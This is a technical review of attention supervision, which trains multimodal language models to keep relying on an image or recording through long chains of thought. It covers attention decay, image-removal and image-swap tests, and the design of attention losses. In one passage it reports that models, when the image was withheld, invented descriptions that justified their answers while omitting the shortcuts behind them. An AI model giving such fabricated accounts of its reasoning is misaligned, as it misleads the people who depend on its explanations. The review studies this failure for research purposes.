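# Attention supervision for keeping long multimodal reasoning faithful to its input

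## How attention works in a multimodal model and what it means to supervise it

A multimodal language model takes an image or a sound recording along with a written question and replies in text. Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, before giving a final answer. As that reasoning gets longer, the share of the model's attention that goes to the image or recording tends to fall, which is called attention decay. The answer may then depend more on the preceding text than on the image or recording.

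Attention supervision tries to prevent this by training the model to improve a number computed from its attention weights. Some methods use the number as an attention loss and differentiate through the weights directly. Others use it as an attention reward, scoring each finished response by its attention weights and favouring those with high scores. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with images far more often than audio.

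### From pixels and sound to tokens

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called a vector. Images must also be converted into vectors. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how this works in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba's Qwen team that many of the experiments use. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts the image into squares 14 pixels on a side and computes a set of features for each square. A smaller network then joins the features of four neighbouring squares and projects them to a single vector of the size that the language model uses for text (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version). These vectors are called image tokens, and the language model handles them just as it handles the vectors of words, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains.

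The number of image tokens depends on the model. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in its successor, Qwen3-VL. Google's Gemma 3 averages neighbouring features more heavily and produces 256 tokens for the same image, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A figure such as "attention per image token" measured on one model therefore does not apply to another. In Qwen3-VL, the image enters the language model at more than one point. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the image tokens inside the first three layers of the language model.

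Sound goes through a similar process. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes converting a recording into a spectrogram, a table of the energy in each frequency band, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder then compresses the columns sixteenfold, so each audio token covers about 160 milliseconds and a one-minute recording becomes 375 tokens. The image and audio tokens together are the input tokens.

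### What an attention head computes

The model writes one token at a time. For each one, it passes the vectors of everything so far (input tokens, question, reasoning already written) through a stack of layers, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all these models, attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another. Information from the image can therefore affect a word of the reasoning only through attention, either directly or by way of earlier words.

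Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention that it uses. Each position has three vectors that the model computes from its current state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the position $t$ that the model is processing, the weight on an earlier position $i$ and the resulting output are

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

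where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The first expression is a softmax. It turns a set of scores, one for each position up to and including $t$, into positive weights that sum to 1. The second adds up the value vectors in proportion to those weights.

Suppose a context has one image token and two text tokens, and the model is processing the second text token. The scores $q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$ are 2 for the image token, 1 for the first text token and 0 for the second. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the output is roughly (7.6, 3.3).

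Attention mass is the share of this weight that goes to a chosen set of positions $S$, given by $\sum_{i \in S} a_{t,i}$. In the example, the attention mass on the image is 0.67. The weights must sum to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Adding a third text token with a score of 2 would reduce the image's mass to 0.40, even though the image token's score would not change.

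The set $S$ can be limited to the evidence region, the part of the image that a person or a model needs in order to answer the question. Datasets usually mark this region with one or more boxes. *Faithful-MR1* (2026), which presents a training method for multimodal reasoning, sums attention over just the image tokens inside such boxes. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the softmax over image tokens alone, which measures how attention is spread within the image but not how much the image receives in total. If a model places 1 percent of its attention on the image, all of it on the right object, that object's share is 1 percent by the first measure and 100 percent by the second.

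A single attention head performs the computation above. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The original transformer had eight heads per layer and six layers in its text-writing half. The language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers, so each token it writes comes with hundreds of weight distributions. An attention map, the heat map that researchers lay over the image, shows one of these distributions or an average of some of them.

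A head's attention weights also don't show what information the head transfers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates the queries and keys, which determine which positions a head takes information from, from the matrices that determine what it takes and how it adds the result to the running state of the current position. The paper analyses small attention-only models, but this separation follows from the algebra of attention and holds for any standard head. In the example, changing the image token's value vector from (10, 0) to (0, 0) leaves the attention mass on the image at 0.67, but the image now contributes nothing.

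### Three things called "faithful"

Papers in this area often promise more faithful reasoning, but they mean at least three different things by it. An example with a coordinate plot helps distinguish them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model several labelled points and asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. In one plot, the lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1.

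Reasoning text is faithful to the image when its descriptions of the image are true. For example, the statement that K8 is the lowest point and lies at −1 is faithful if the plot shows this. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) measures this kind of faithfulness by separating the steps in a chain of thought that describe the image from those that reason about it, then using other models to judge each descriptive step against the image. The paper points out that a model can reach the right answer through false descriptions, or describe everything correctly and still get the answer wrong.

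Reasoning text can also be faithful to the process, meaning that it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. This is much harder to check. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tests a minimal requirement, that the final answer agree with the conclusion of the written reasoning, and reports a case where the answer was right but the reasoning had reached a different conclusion. Even when the two agree, this is only weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful to the process. When *MIRAGE* (2026) withheld the image, models often described one anyway, with details that would justify their chosen answer, and did not mention the shortcuts that had probably produced that answer. These descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images.

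The third sense concerns whether the answer depends on the image. Ye and colleagues made a second version of the plot in which only K8 moves, to (6, −1). The question stays the same, but the right answer becomes 6. A model that still answers −1 was not relying on the position of K8, even if it described the first plot accurately.

Input reliance is the name for this dependence: how much the output changes when an experimenter removes, masks or replaces the input. One can measure it on whole answers, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does by comparing responses with and without the image. Or one can measure it token by token. *Faithful-MR1* runs the same response through the model twice, once with the original image and once with the evidence region masked, and computes at each position

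$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \parallel \tilde{p}_t)$$

where $p_t$ and $\tilde{p}_t$ are the two sets of next-token probabilities. The KL divergence is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate.

Input reliance is the main test for attention supervision because these methods aim to make a model depend more on its input, and because the test requires no judgement about whether a piece of text is sincere. Accuracy still has to be measured separately, since a model can depend heavily on an image and misread it. High accuracy does not establish input reliance, because many benchmark questions can be partly answered from their wording. When Ye and colleagues removed the images, a 3-billion-parameter model kept 66 percent of its above-chance accuracy on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a visual mathematics benchmark, and 27 percent on BLINK, a visual perception benchmark.

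### Training on correct answers alone

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. In outcome-only RL, the reward for an attempt depends on whether the final answer is correct and sometimes on whether the response follows a required format. DeepSeek made the approach famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first of the paper's two models received only these two rewards, with no constraint on the content of its reasoning.

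The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ complete responses, called rollouts. DeepSeek used 64 per question in the earlier work and 16 in the later. A program gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which compares it with the rest of the group:

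$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model to make tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens from those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. If the only reward is a final one, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage.

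Suppose a group has four rollouts and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 (dividing by $G$, as *MedLoc-R1* (2026) does). The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and each of the others would get −0.58. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing through its rewards, even when all four are wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO that several attention methods build on, trains only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

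Suppose the question is whether a cup stands to the left of a laptop, and the correct answer is yes. The first rollout answers yes based on where the two objects are in the image. The second answers yes but would have done so for any image. The third locates both objects correctly but confuses left with right and answers no. The fourth guesses no. GRPO treats the first two identically, and it discourages the third rollout's accurate description as much as the fourth's guess. Hu and colleagues call this a perception credit assignment problem. The reward depends only on the answer, which does not show which part of the image, if any, produced it.

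The effect shows up in real training runs. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They varied only whether each question came with its real diagram, no image, or a blank gray canvas, then tested every version with the real diagrams. Accuracy started at 0.175 and rose by 0.238 after training with real diagrams, 0.137 with no image, and 0.125 with the gray canvas. More than half of the improvement therefore required no visual information during training. At 7 billion parameters, training with the gray canvas produced 78 percent of the improvement seen with real diagrams (95 percent interval, 64 to 92). Learning to format answers does not alone explain the 3-billion-parameter result, which held up on questions where the model already gave a usable answer before training.

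These models do use images. Removing the diagrams at test time erased nearly all the gains, even for the versions trained without seeing them. But during training, the models had largely learned something other than how to use diagrams. Longer training with real diagrams could even make them worse at reading plots. Over 400 steps, with the vision encoder also being trained, benchmark accuracy rose to about 0.44, while accuracy at locating and reading a named point in a plot fell from 0.455 to about 0.41.

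The same reward can teach a visual skill if answering the questions requires it. On plots like the one with K8, where a model without the image almost never answers correctly, GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding and reading the target from 0.425 to 0.875. So the problem comes from combining an answer-only reward with questions that a model can often answer correctly without looking at the image, and most ordinary training sets probably contain many such questions.

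Attention supervision keeps the same questions and adds a training signal for where the model attends. Hu and colleagues offer some motivation for this. They found that in a model trained only on answers, the risk of hallucination rose as attention within the image diverged from the evidence region. But this is a correlation, and an attention head can put more weight on the evidence without making the answer depend on it any more than before. The question to settle is whether training a model's attention changes its decisions or only its attention maps.

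## Checking whether a model stops using its input as it reasons

Before training a model to keep attending to its input, it makes sense to check whether it has stopped using that input. Removing or replacing the image partway through the reasoning tests this directly. Tracking attention mass on the image or recording over the course of a response is easy but less informative, because attention mass falls in almost every long response, including many in which nothing has gone wrong.

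### Attention mass falls even when the model's preferences stay the same

Suppose an image supplies 1,000 tokens, the rest of the prompt supplies 200, and the model gives every token equal weight. When the model begins to write, the image's attention mass is 1,000/1,200, or 83 percent. After it has written 4,000 tokens, the image's attention mass is 1,000/5,200, or 19 percent. Each image token still gets as much weight as any other, but more tokens share the total.

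In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) calls this dilution and analyzes it for text-only models. If all tokens are weighted equally, a prompt of $P$ tokens receives $P/(P+i)$ of the attention after the model has written $i$ tokens. *Look on Demand* (2026) makes the same point about images.

This effect influences any measure that compares attention mass early and late in a response. *Remember-R1* (2026), for instance, measures visual forgetting as the average attention mass on image tokens early in a response minus the average late in the response. The model in the example would score high on forgetting, although it treats the image exactly as it did at the start.

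A per-token correction separates the two. It divides the average weight on an image token by the average weight on any other token:

$$r_t = \frac{m_t / N}{(1 - m_t)/(P + t)}$$

Here $m_t$ is the attention mass on the image after $t$ written tokens, $N$ is the number of image tokens and $P$ is the number of other prompt tokens. In the example, $r_t$ is 1 at the start and still 1 after 4,000 tokens. If the measured mass were then 10 percent instead of 19, $r_t$ would be 0.47. An image token would be getting about half the weight of other tokens, which would be a real drop in the model's relative attention to the image.

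The correction needs care because trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token, known as an attention sink, even though it carries little information. The sink inflates the average for "other tokens" most when there are few of them, so $r_t$ can rise over a response just because the sink's effect on that average shrinks as tokens are added. Leaving the sink out of the calculation avoids this.

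Dilution is mechanical, but it can still matter because a smaller share of attention means a smaller direct contribution from the image. Cancelling the effect would take a large change in the model's preference. To keep the image's share at 83 percent after 4,000 written tokens, the model would have to give each image token 21 times the weight of a text token. A training loss that penalises any fall in attention mass therefore pushes the model to favour the image more and more strongly as the response goes on.

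Xiang tried a compensation of this kind on text-only models by adding a bias to the prompt's attention scores. The bias stopped or reversed the decay of the prompt's influence. A mild version made the models follow instructions better, but also made them slightly worse at predicting text and prone to echoing the instructions.

### How much attention models lose, and when the loss matters

In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) measured the decline in three reasoning models: Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. They took 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. MathVista covers mathematics with figures, HallusionBench uses images altered to contradict what a model would predict, and MMMU_Pro contains expert-level questions in science and engineering. For each of the 900 questions, two annotators drew boxes around every image region a person would need to answer it.

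They then recorded attention at seven points in each response, from the first token of reasoning to the last token of the answer. To choose which layers to measure, they checked on 100 separate images which layers' attention best picked out the boxed region, and kept a block of six for each model. These were the first six layers in both Qwen models but layers 15 to 20 in GLM, so measuring the same layers in every model would have been misleading.

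Attention mass on the whole image fell by 65 to 91 percent across all nine combinations of model and benchmark. In Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, for example, it fell from 11.5 percent at the start to 1.5 percent at the end. Attention mass on the evidence region fell by 53 to 91 percent (an appendix table gives the lowest figure as 57).

Raghu and Pandev argue that the second result rules out a benign explanation, in which the model merely shifts attention from the background to the relevant part of the image. It does, but much of the measured decline could still be dilution, which shrinks every image token's share of attention, inside and outside the boxes. The measurements are absolute attention masses with no correction for length, and the fall from 83 to 19 percent in the example above is already a relative loss of 77 percent. In both Qwen models, the attention that remained on the image became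 more concentrated on the evidence region.

They checked whether attention to the image was a stand-in for response length. The two were only moderately correlated (−0.43), and cumulative attention usually still helped predict correct answers after controlling for length. The measurement therefore carries some information beyond length, but this doesn't show how much of the decay goes beyond dilution.

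The link between low attention to the image and wrong answers depended on the task. Raghu and Pandev fitted a regression that predicted correctness from the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, its cumulative attention to the image, the interaction between them, and response length. On MMMU_Pro, responses that combined high confidence with little attention to the image were wrong more often than the separate effects of confidence and attention would predict. This effect was statistically significant for GLM and Qwen3-VL-8B. It did not appear on MathVista.

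Among GLM's confident responses on MMMU_Pro, 33 percent were wrong when attention to the image was low and 6 percent when it was higher. On MathVista, 0 percent were wrong when attention was low and 8 percent when it was higher. The low-attention groups contained only about six and eight responses, so the regression is better evidence than these raw error rates.

A practical test showed the same split. Raghu and Pandev started with a monitor that used uncertainty alone to accept the 90 percent of responses with the lowest predicted risk. They then made it also reject the 5 percent of accepted responses with the least attention to the image, and loosened the uncertainty threshold to bring acceptance back to 90 percent. For GLM, the error rate among accepted responses fell by 1.9 percentage points on MMMU_Pro and rose by 1.9 points on MathVista. Across all 18 combinations of model, training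 benchmark and test benchmark, the extra rule helped in 6 and hurt in 12.

Their explanation is that some tasks require repeated reference to the image, while others can be solved symbolically after an early reading of it. Once a model has correctly written down that a right triangle has legs of 3 and 4, it can find the hypotenuse without the diagram. Attention to the image can then fall to nearly zero without making the answer less accurate.

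Other work also suggests that most reasoning does not need the image directly. *Reasoning Within the Mind* (2025) altered the image and measured how much the model's output changed at each token. Only a small share of tokens depended strongly on the image, and this dependence varied widely between responses from the same model. *MM-ContextFold* (2026) studied agents that search for information over several steps. An annotator model labeled 95.2 percent of first-step reasoning texts as needing the image. From the second step on, most texts used information that earlier text had already extracted from the image.

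Attention decay alone therefore doesn't justify a penalty. The results from *Don't Blink* are correlational, as its authors acknowledge, and they concern a monitor, not a training method. But if low attention signals a problem on one kind of question and normal progress on another, penalizing it equally on both will probably discourage some good reasoning.

### Making the reasoning longer

If long reasoning makes a model rely less on the image, then forcing it to reason for longer should hurt its performance, especially on questions that are mostly about what the image shows. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five multimodal reasoning models and six benchmarks, controlling the length of reasoning in three ways. The first was a fixed token budget. The second stopped the model partway and appended the word "Wait" so that it would continue. The third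 added a vector to the model's internal state at every layer. This vector was the average state during long responses minus the average during short ones, and scaling it up or down made the reasoning longer or shorter.

As reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell. It peaked at longer lengths on mathematical benchmarks such as MathVista than on perception benchmarks. The models did worse on both kinds of task when their reasoning was left empty, so removing it entirely would not solve the problem.

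This is better evidence than comparing naturally long responses with naturally short ones, because hard questions tend to produce long responses. It has two weaknesses. First, the plotted lengths reach only about 600 tokens for reasoning tasks and 300 for perception tasks, which is short for a reasoning model (Raghu and Pandev allowed 8,192). Second, attention to the image fell when Liu and colleagues forced longer reasoning, but the added vector could have damaged other things too. The experiment therefore shows that extra length can hurt, but not that lost attention is the reason.

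An even simpler test is to compare a model's performance with and without written reasoning. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison across 12 kinds of task. Reasoning lowered average performance by 4.6 points on locating objects and 4.8 points on counting them, but raised it by 6.1 points on mathematics and 4.9 points on problems with several images. A team can run this comparison in an afternoon to get a rough idea of which tasks may need closer testing.

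### Removing the image partway through

The most direct way to check whether a model uses the image late in its reasoning is to remove the image. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (Sun, Sun et al., 2025) reports this test on QVQ-72B-Preview, a 72-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen team. The researchers first excluded the 30.9 percent of MathVista questions that the model could answer from the text alone. On the remaining questions, they let the model reason normally, cut off its response at one of eight points, deleted the image and had the model finish from its own text.

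Accuracy was 43.1 percent with the image present throughout and 40.9 percent when it was removed halfway through. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The model had therefore gotten nearly all of the image's benefit by the middle of the response.

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, ran a broader version with eight models of 2 to 38 billion parameters. They deleted all image tokens after a fixed number of written tokens. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B, in percent, shows how much the result depends on the task:

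| Image removed after | WeMath (mathematics) | LogicVista (visual logic) | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 67.6 | 27.9 | 74.2 |
| 100 tokens | 70.3 | 35.5 | 75.5 |
| 200 tokens | 73.6 | 46.0 | 75.6 |
| 300 tokens | 73.9 | 47.5 | 75.6 |
| Never | 74.3 | 51.6 | 75.7 |

This model was still using the image after 300 tokens on LogicVista, but on HallusionBench it needed the image for hardly more than the first 50. The HallusionBench results for later removals are weaker evidence than they seem, because removing the image at token 200 cannot affect a response that has already ended. Sammani and Deligiannis report the average share of the prompt that each removal saved, counting zero for responses that had finished or that ran longer than the original. For this model on HallusionBench, the saving fell from 53 percent with removal at token 50 to 5 percent at token 200. Future tests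 could avoid this problem by removing the image at a fraction of each response's length, as Sun and colleagues did, or by reporting results only for responses that were still going.

If performance drops a lot when the image is removed late in the reasoning, the model was still using it. If performance drops only a little, Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on its own text, while Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the image has become redundant and can be removed to save memory. Both interpretations fit the results. If the first half of the reasoning describes the image correctly or already contains the answer, the model no longer needs the image. Testing whether the model would go back to the image when it needed to requires text that contains errors.

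### Replacing the image: VisualSwap

Reasoning models often write things like "let me check the figure again," but such remarks are not good evidence that a model has consulted the image. Jin and colleagues found that these remarks become steadily rarer as a response goes on, while remarks about the reasoning itself increase until about the middle and then decline. When they hid crucial parts of the image behind a mosaic, the models wrote more remarks of both kinds but seldom declined to answer.

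Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, built VisualSwap to test whether a model stops using its input as it reasons. It uses 800 pairs of images, 200 from each of four benchmarks. The two images in a pair look very similar and suit the same question, but they differ in a detail that changes the answer, such as an angle of 50 degrees instead of 60. Human annotators made the second image in each pair with an AI image editor. People can see the differences; five volunteers each found every one in the 50 pairs they were given.

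The model first completes its reasoning about one image. The experimenters then replace the image with its partner, append a sentence that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again," and let the model continue the same response. They reprocess the whole context with the new image, so all that remains of the old image is the text written about it. A model that uses the new image should detect that its earlier description no longer fits.

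Mostly, the models did not, and all 15 lost accuracy after the swap, by between 18 and 60 points. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the largest model in the test, dropped from 88.8 percent to 34.1 percent. Versions trained to reason at length did much worse than the corresponding instruct versions. For example, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48 points, while the instruct version lost 18. Size did not help either, since the 8-billion-parameter thinking model lost 39 points and the 235-billion-parameter one lost 55.

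Shi and colleagues then closed the model's response after the swap and added a new user message: "Check the image again and re-examine." The rest of the context stayed the same, with the new image in the same place and all the old reasoning still there.

| Qwen3-VL model | First image alone | Second image alone | After swap, model continues | After swap, user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 67.5 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
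| 8B Thinking | 76.0 | 75.8 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| 235B Instruct | 81.1 | 82.8 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| 235B Thinking | 88.8 | 84.4 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The largest thinking model recovered to 85.4 percent, which is essentially a full recovery because it scores 84.4 percent when it sees only the second image. The 88.8 percent baseline matches its accuracy on the first image, so the fairest estimate of the loss is 50 points instead of 55. The smaller models recovered only partly.

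Several follow-up experiments make it less likely that the failure is an artefact of the set-up:

- The more of the old reasoning the experimenters kept, the worse the models did. On the MathVista pairs, the 235B thinking model scored 93.5 percent with none of it, 53.5 percent with half and 29.5 percent with all of it.
- Swapping the image at a point where the model had written a "wait" of its own accord gave about the same result as appending the sentence (35.3 percent against 34.1).
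- When the new image had nothing to do with the old one, the 235B thinking model remarked on the change or revised its answer in only 36 percent of cases. After a user's request, it did so in 98 percent.
- Among questions that it got wrong both before and after the swap, it made the same mistake in 72 of 80 cases.

They also tried to isolate what makes the user's message work. Inserting only the markers that separate turns, with no text, raised the 235B thinking model's accuracy to 37.9 percent. Inserting a strange but meaningful warning about a mismatched image and a required inspection into the model's own response raised it to 47.8 percent. Both results were well below the accuracy with the full message in its own turn.

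The recovery implies that the failure is largely a matter of when the model uses the image. The model can read the new image even with thousands of tokens of contradictory reasoning in its context, but it doesn't do so while continuing its own response. This is encouraging for attention supervision, since it should be easier to train a model to use its input while reasoning than to train it to see better.

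Images do not normally change in the middle of a response, though, so a model can usually rely on its own earlier description. VisualSwap shows that models fail to correct a description that has become false, but not how often this causes mistakes in ordinary use. A user who asks for another check is also hinting that something is wrong, which may make the model more likely to abandon its answer as well as more likely to consult the image. Abandoning answers more readily could not alone produce 85 percent accuracy, but it could account for part of the difference.

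Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to insufficient attention, because the user's message increased attention to the image by more than the model's own remark did. In the 235B thinking model, however, attention started lower in the condition with a user message, and the levels afterwards were fairly close. At the four layers they report, attention was between 1 and 29 percent higher after the user's message, while accuracy differed by 51 points. The total amount of attention on the image seems unable to explain a gap that large unless the conditions also differ in where the attention goes or what the model does with it.

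Attention does have some causal effect here. When Shi and colleagues doubled the weights on image tokens in every layer and head after the swap, the 8B thinking model rose from 36.6 to 54.8 percent without training. This recovered a good part of the loss, but the model remained well below the 67.5 percent it reached with a user's request.

### The same question for audio

The evidence for audio is thinner. In *When Scaling Fails*, Mao, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe "audio perception decay" in models that reason about recordings. They had Gemini 3 Pro caption each recording, then sort the sounds mentioned in a model's reasoning into categories such as correctly used, invented and misused. Perception accuracy is the share of mentioned sounds that the reasoning model identified correctly and used to address the question.

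In the four open models they plotted, perception accuracy and answer accuracy both fell as responses got longer, and the two were correlated at 0.65 to 0.91. Both stayed stable in two commercial models. Scores were often low, with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reaching only 31.7 percent. Mao and colleagues raised this to 63.5 percent by training the model with a method that rewards accurate descriptions of the sounds and careful reasoning from them.

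This measures whether the written reasoning is true to the recording, not whether the answer depends on the recording. The models also determined the length of their own reasoning, so difficult recordings may have produced both longer reasoning and more errors. Forcing the length, as Liu and colleagues did for images, would help to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. An audio version of VisualSwap, in which an experimenter changes one sound partway through a response, would also help.

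### When supervision is worth trying

None of this work provides a threshold for deciding when a model needs attention supervision. But the experiments suggest a sequence of checks, all of which a team can run on its own model before any training:

1. Keep only questions that the model fails without the image. On the others, a correct answer says nothing about input reliance.
2. Have the model answer these questions normally, then ask it in a new message to check the image again. Count how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. For comparison, ask it to check its reasoning without mentioning the image. If the request about the image fixes few additional errors, then the model is probably misreading the image or reasoning badly, and more attention late in the response is unlikely to help.
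3. Replace the image partway through with one that changes the answer. If the model's final answer follows the new image, it is already using its input.
4. Measure $r_t$ on the evidence region at the points where errors occur, then increase the attention weights there without training, as in the doubling experiment. If accuracy does not improve, a loss that raises the same weights is a poor bet.

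Attention supervision is worth trying if asking the model to look again fixes a substantial share of real errors, the answer doesn't change to match a swapped image, and manually raising attention to the image recovers some of the lost accuracy. It should be limited to the kinds of question where this happens, and exclude those that need only symbolic reasoning after the first reading. If a follow-up message fixes most of the errors and the extra inference is acceptable, sending one automatically or supplying the image again may be a better first step than training.

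## Choosing which attention to supervise and training it on worked solutions

Designing an attention loss means deciding whether to measure how much attention the input receives or where in the input it goes, at which tokens to measure it, and in which layers and heads. Published methods differ on all three, and some choices make the model worse than using no attention loss.

The simplest place to add such a loss is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. The objective becomes

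$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{attn}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ penalises low probability on the solution's next token and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attention loss.

### How much attention, and where it goes

*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) supervises the total amount of attention on the image. Its loss is $-\log m$, averaged over the reasoning tokens, where $m$ is a reasoning token's attention mass on all image tokens. This requires no annotation, but every image token counts equally, so a model can lower the loss by attending to blank background.

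EASE, by Hu and colleagues, and *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2025) instead supervise where attention goes. Both normalise attention over the image tokens alone and penalise its KL divergence from a target map centred on the evidence. Adding the same positive constant to every image token's score would raise the image's share of total attention, but the constant cancels in the softmax over image tokens, so the loss stays the same and does not encourage this change. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supervises where attention goes, not how much the response depends on the image.

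A third option is to supervise the attention mass on the evidence region, as *Faithful-MR1* does. If $c$ is the evidence region's share of the attention on the image, then this mass is $s = mc$, and

$$-\log s = -\log m - \log c$$

A penalty on low $s$ therefore accounts for both the amount and the location of attention. For example, with $m = 0.10$ and $c = 0.5$, doubling either value lowers the penalty by 0.69. This option needs boxes, and it can require a very unusual attention pattern. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that, averaged across layers, only 2.3 percent of the last answer token's attention went to the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 10.9 percent in the older LLaVA-1.5.

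None of these losses can correct a misreading. Hu and colleagues describe a question about whether one gray box is smaller than another, in an image where surrounding blue squares create a size illusion. Their trained model attended to the gray boxes but still gave the answer the illusion suggests.

### Which tokens

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki supervise the attention of only the last token of the answer. That suits their tasks, such as counting how many times two lines cross, because the answers are short. In a long response, supervising only that token would leave the attention of the reasoning tokens unsupervised.

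*ChronoVision* (2026) has the model first write a short phrase that identifies the relevant region, and supervises the attention of the tokens in that phrase. *Faithful-MR1* supervises a single special token that comes after the question and before the reasoning. This token can gather information from the evidence region for later tokens to retrieve. But the loss doesn't apply to the reasoning tokens' attention, so it addresses attention decay only indirectly.

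Sinha and colleagues supervise every reasoning token, which targets the decay directly. But this also trains the model to attend to the image during steps that only rearrange an equation, where low attention may be harmless. Hu and colleagues sample up to 64 tokens per response to save memory, but the sample can still include such steps. A more selective loss could cover only the tokens whose probabilities change when the evidence is masked. The second stage of *Faithful-MR1* uses this idea in a reward.

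### Which layers and heads

Two studies compared layers directly and got different results. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B by reinforcement learning and averaged its accuracy on three benchmarks covering visual search, hallucination and school-level problems. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to count line crossings. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Layers supervised | Qwen3-VL-4B, three benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, line crossings |
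|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 62.6 |
| A quarter of the way up | 78.6 | not tested |
| About halfway up | 80.4 | 63.0 |
| Two thirds of the way up | 81.8 | not tested |
| Top four | not tested | 68.7 |
| Last | 78.1 | 65.4 |
| All | not tested | 70.2 |

For Qwen3-VL-4B, whether the loss helped depended on the layer. Compared with outcome-only DAPO, supervising the best layer raised the score by 2.2 points, while supervising an early layer or the last one lowered it by 1.0 and 1.5 points respectively. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supervising the last layer helped, but supervising the middle layers hardly did. Both results could be right, because the two experiments differ in model, task, training method and supervised tokens. The line-crossing test set had only about 240 images, so the gap between supervising all layers and supervising the top four is about four images.

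Other methods also differ in which layers they use. *Faithful-MR1* uses the last four layers, *Remember-R1* computes its attention rewards from the last layer, and *ChronoVision* uses one intermediate layer.

The layers whose attention best locates the evidence may not be the best ones to supervise. Raghu and Pandev found that the first six layers of Qwen3-VL locate it best, but Hu and colleagues got their best result from that model by supervising attention much higher up, although they did not test the first six. Perhaps a layer that already finds the evidence gains little from training. The layers that locate evidence best also vary by architecture. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) likewise reports different attention patterns across models. In LLaVA, attention within the image narrows sharply at layer 2, then changes little until it spreads out again at the last layer. In Qwen2-VL,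 it narrows again at layers 17 and 25.

In practice, this means tuning which layers to supervise for each model and task. Reasonable candidates are the layer two thirds of the way up, the top four layers, and all layers, since each has worked in at least one case. The comparison should include a run with the same data and no attention loss. Otherwise a team could pick the best candidate without noticing that all of them made the model worse than training without the loss.

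Accuracy also depends on how the loss is applied across attention heads. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki got their 70.2 percent by averaging the heads in each layer before computing the loss. Accuracy was 67.3 percent when they applied the loss to each head separately, and 64.8 percent when they supervised only five heads that already attended strongly to the image and the target.

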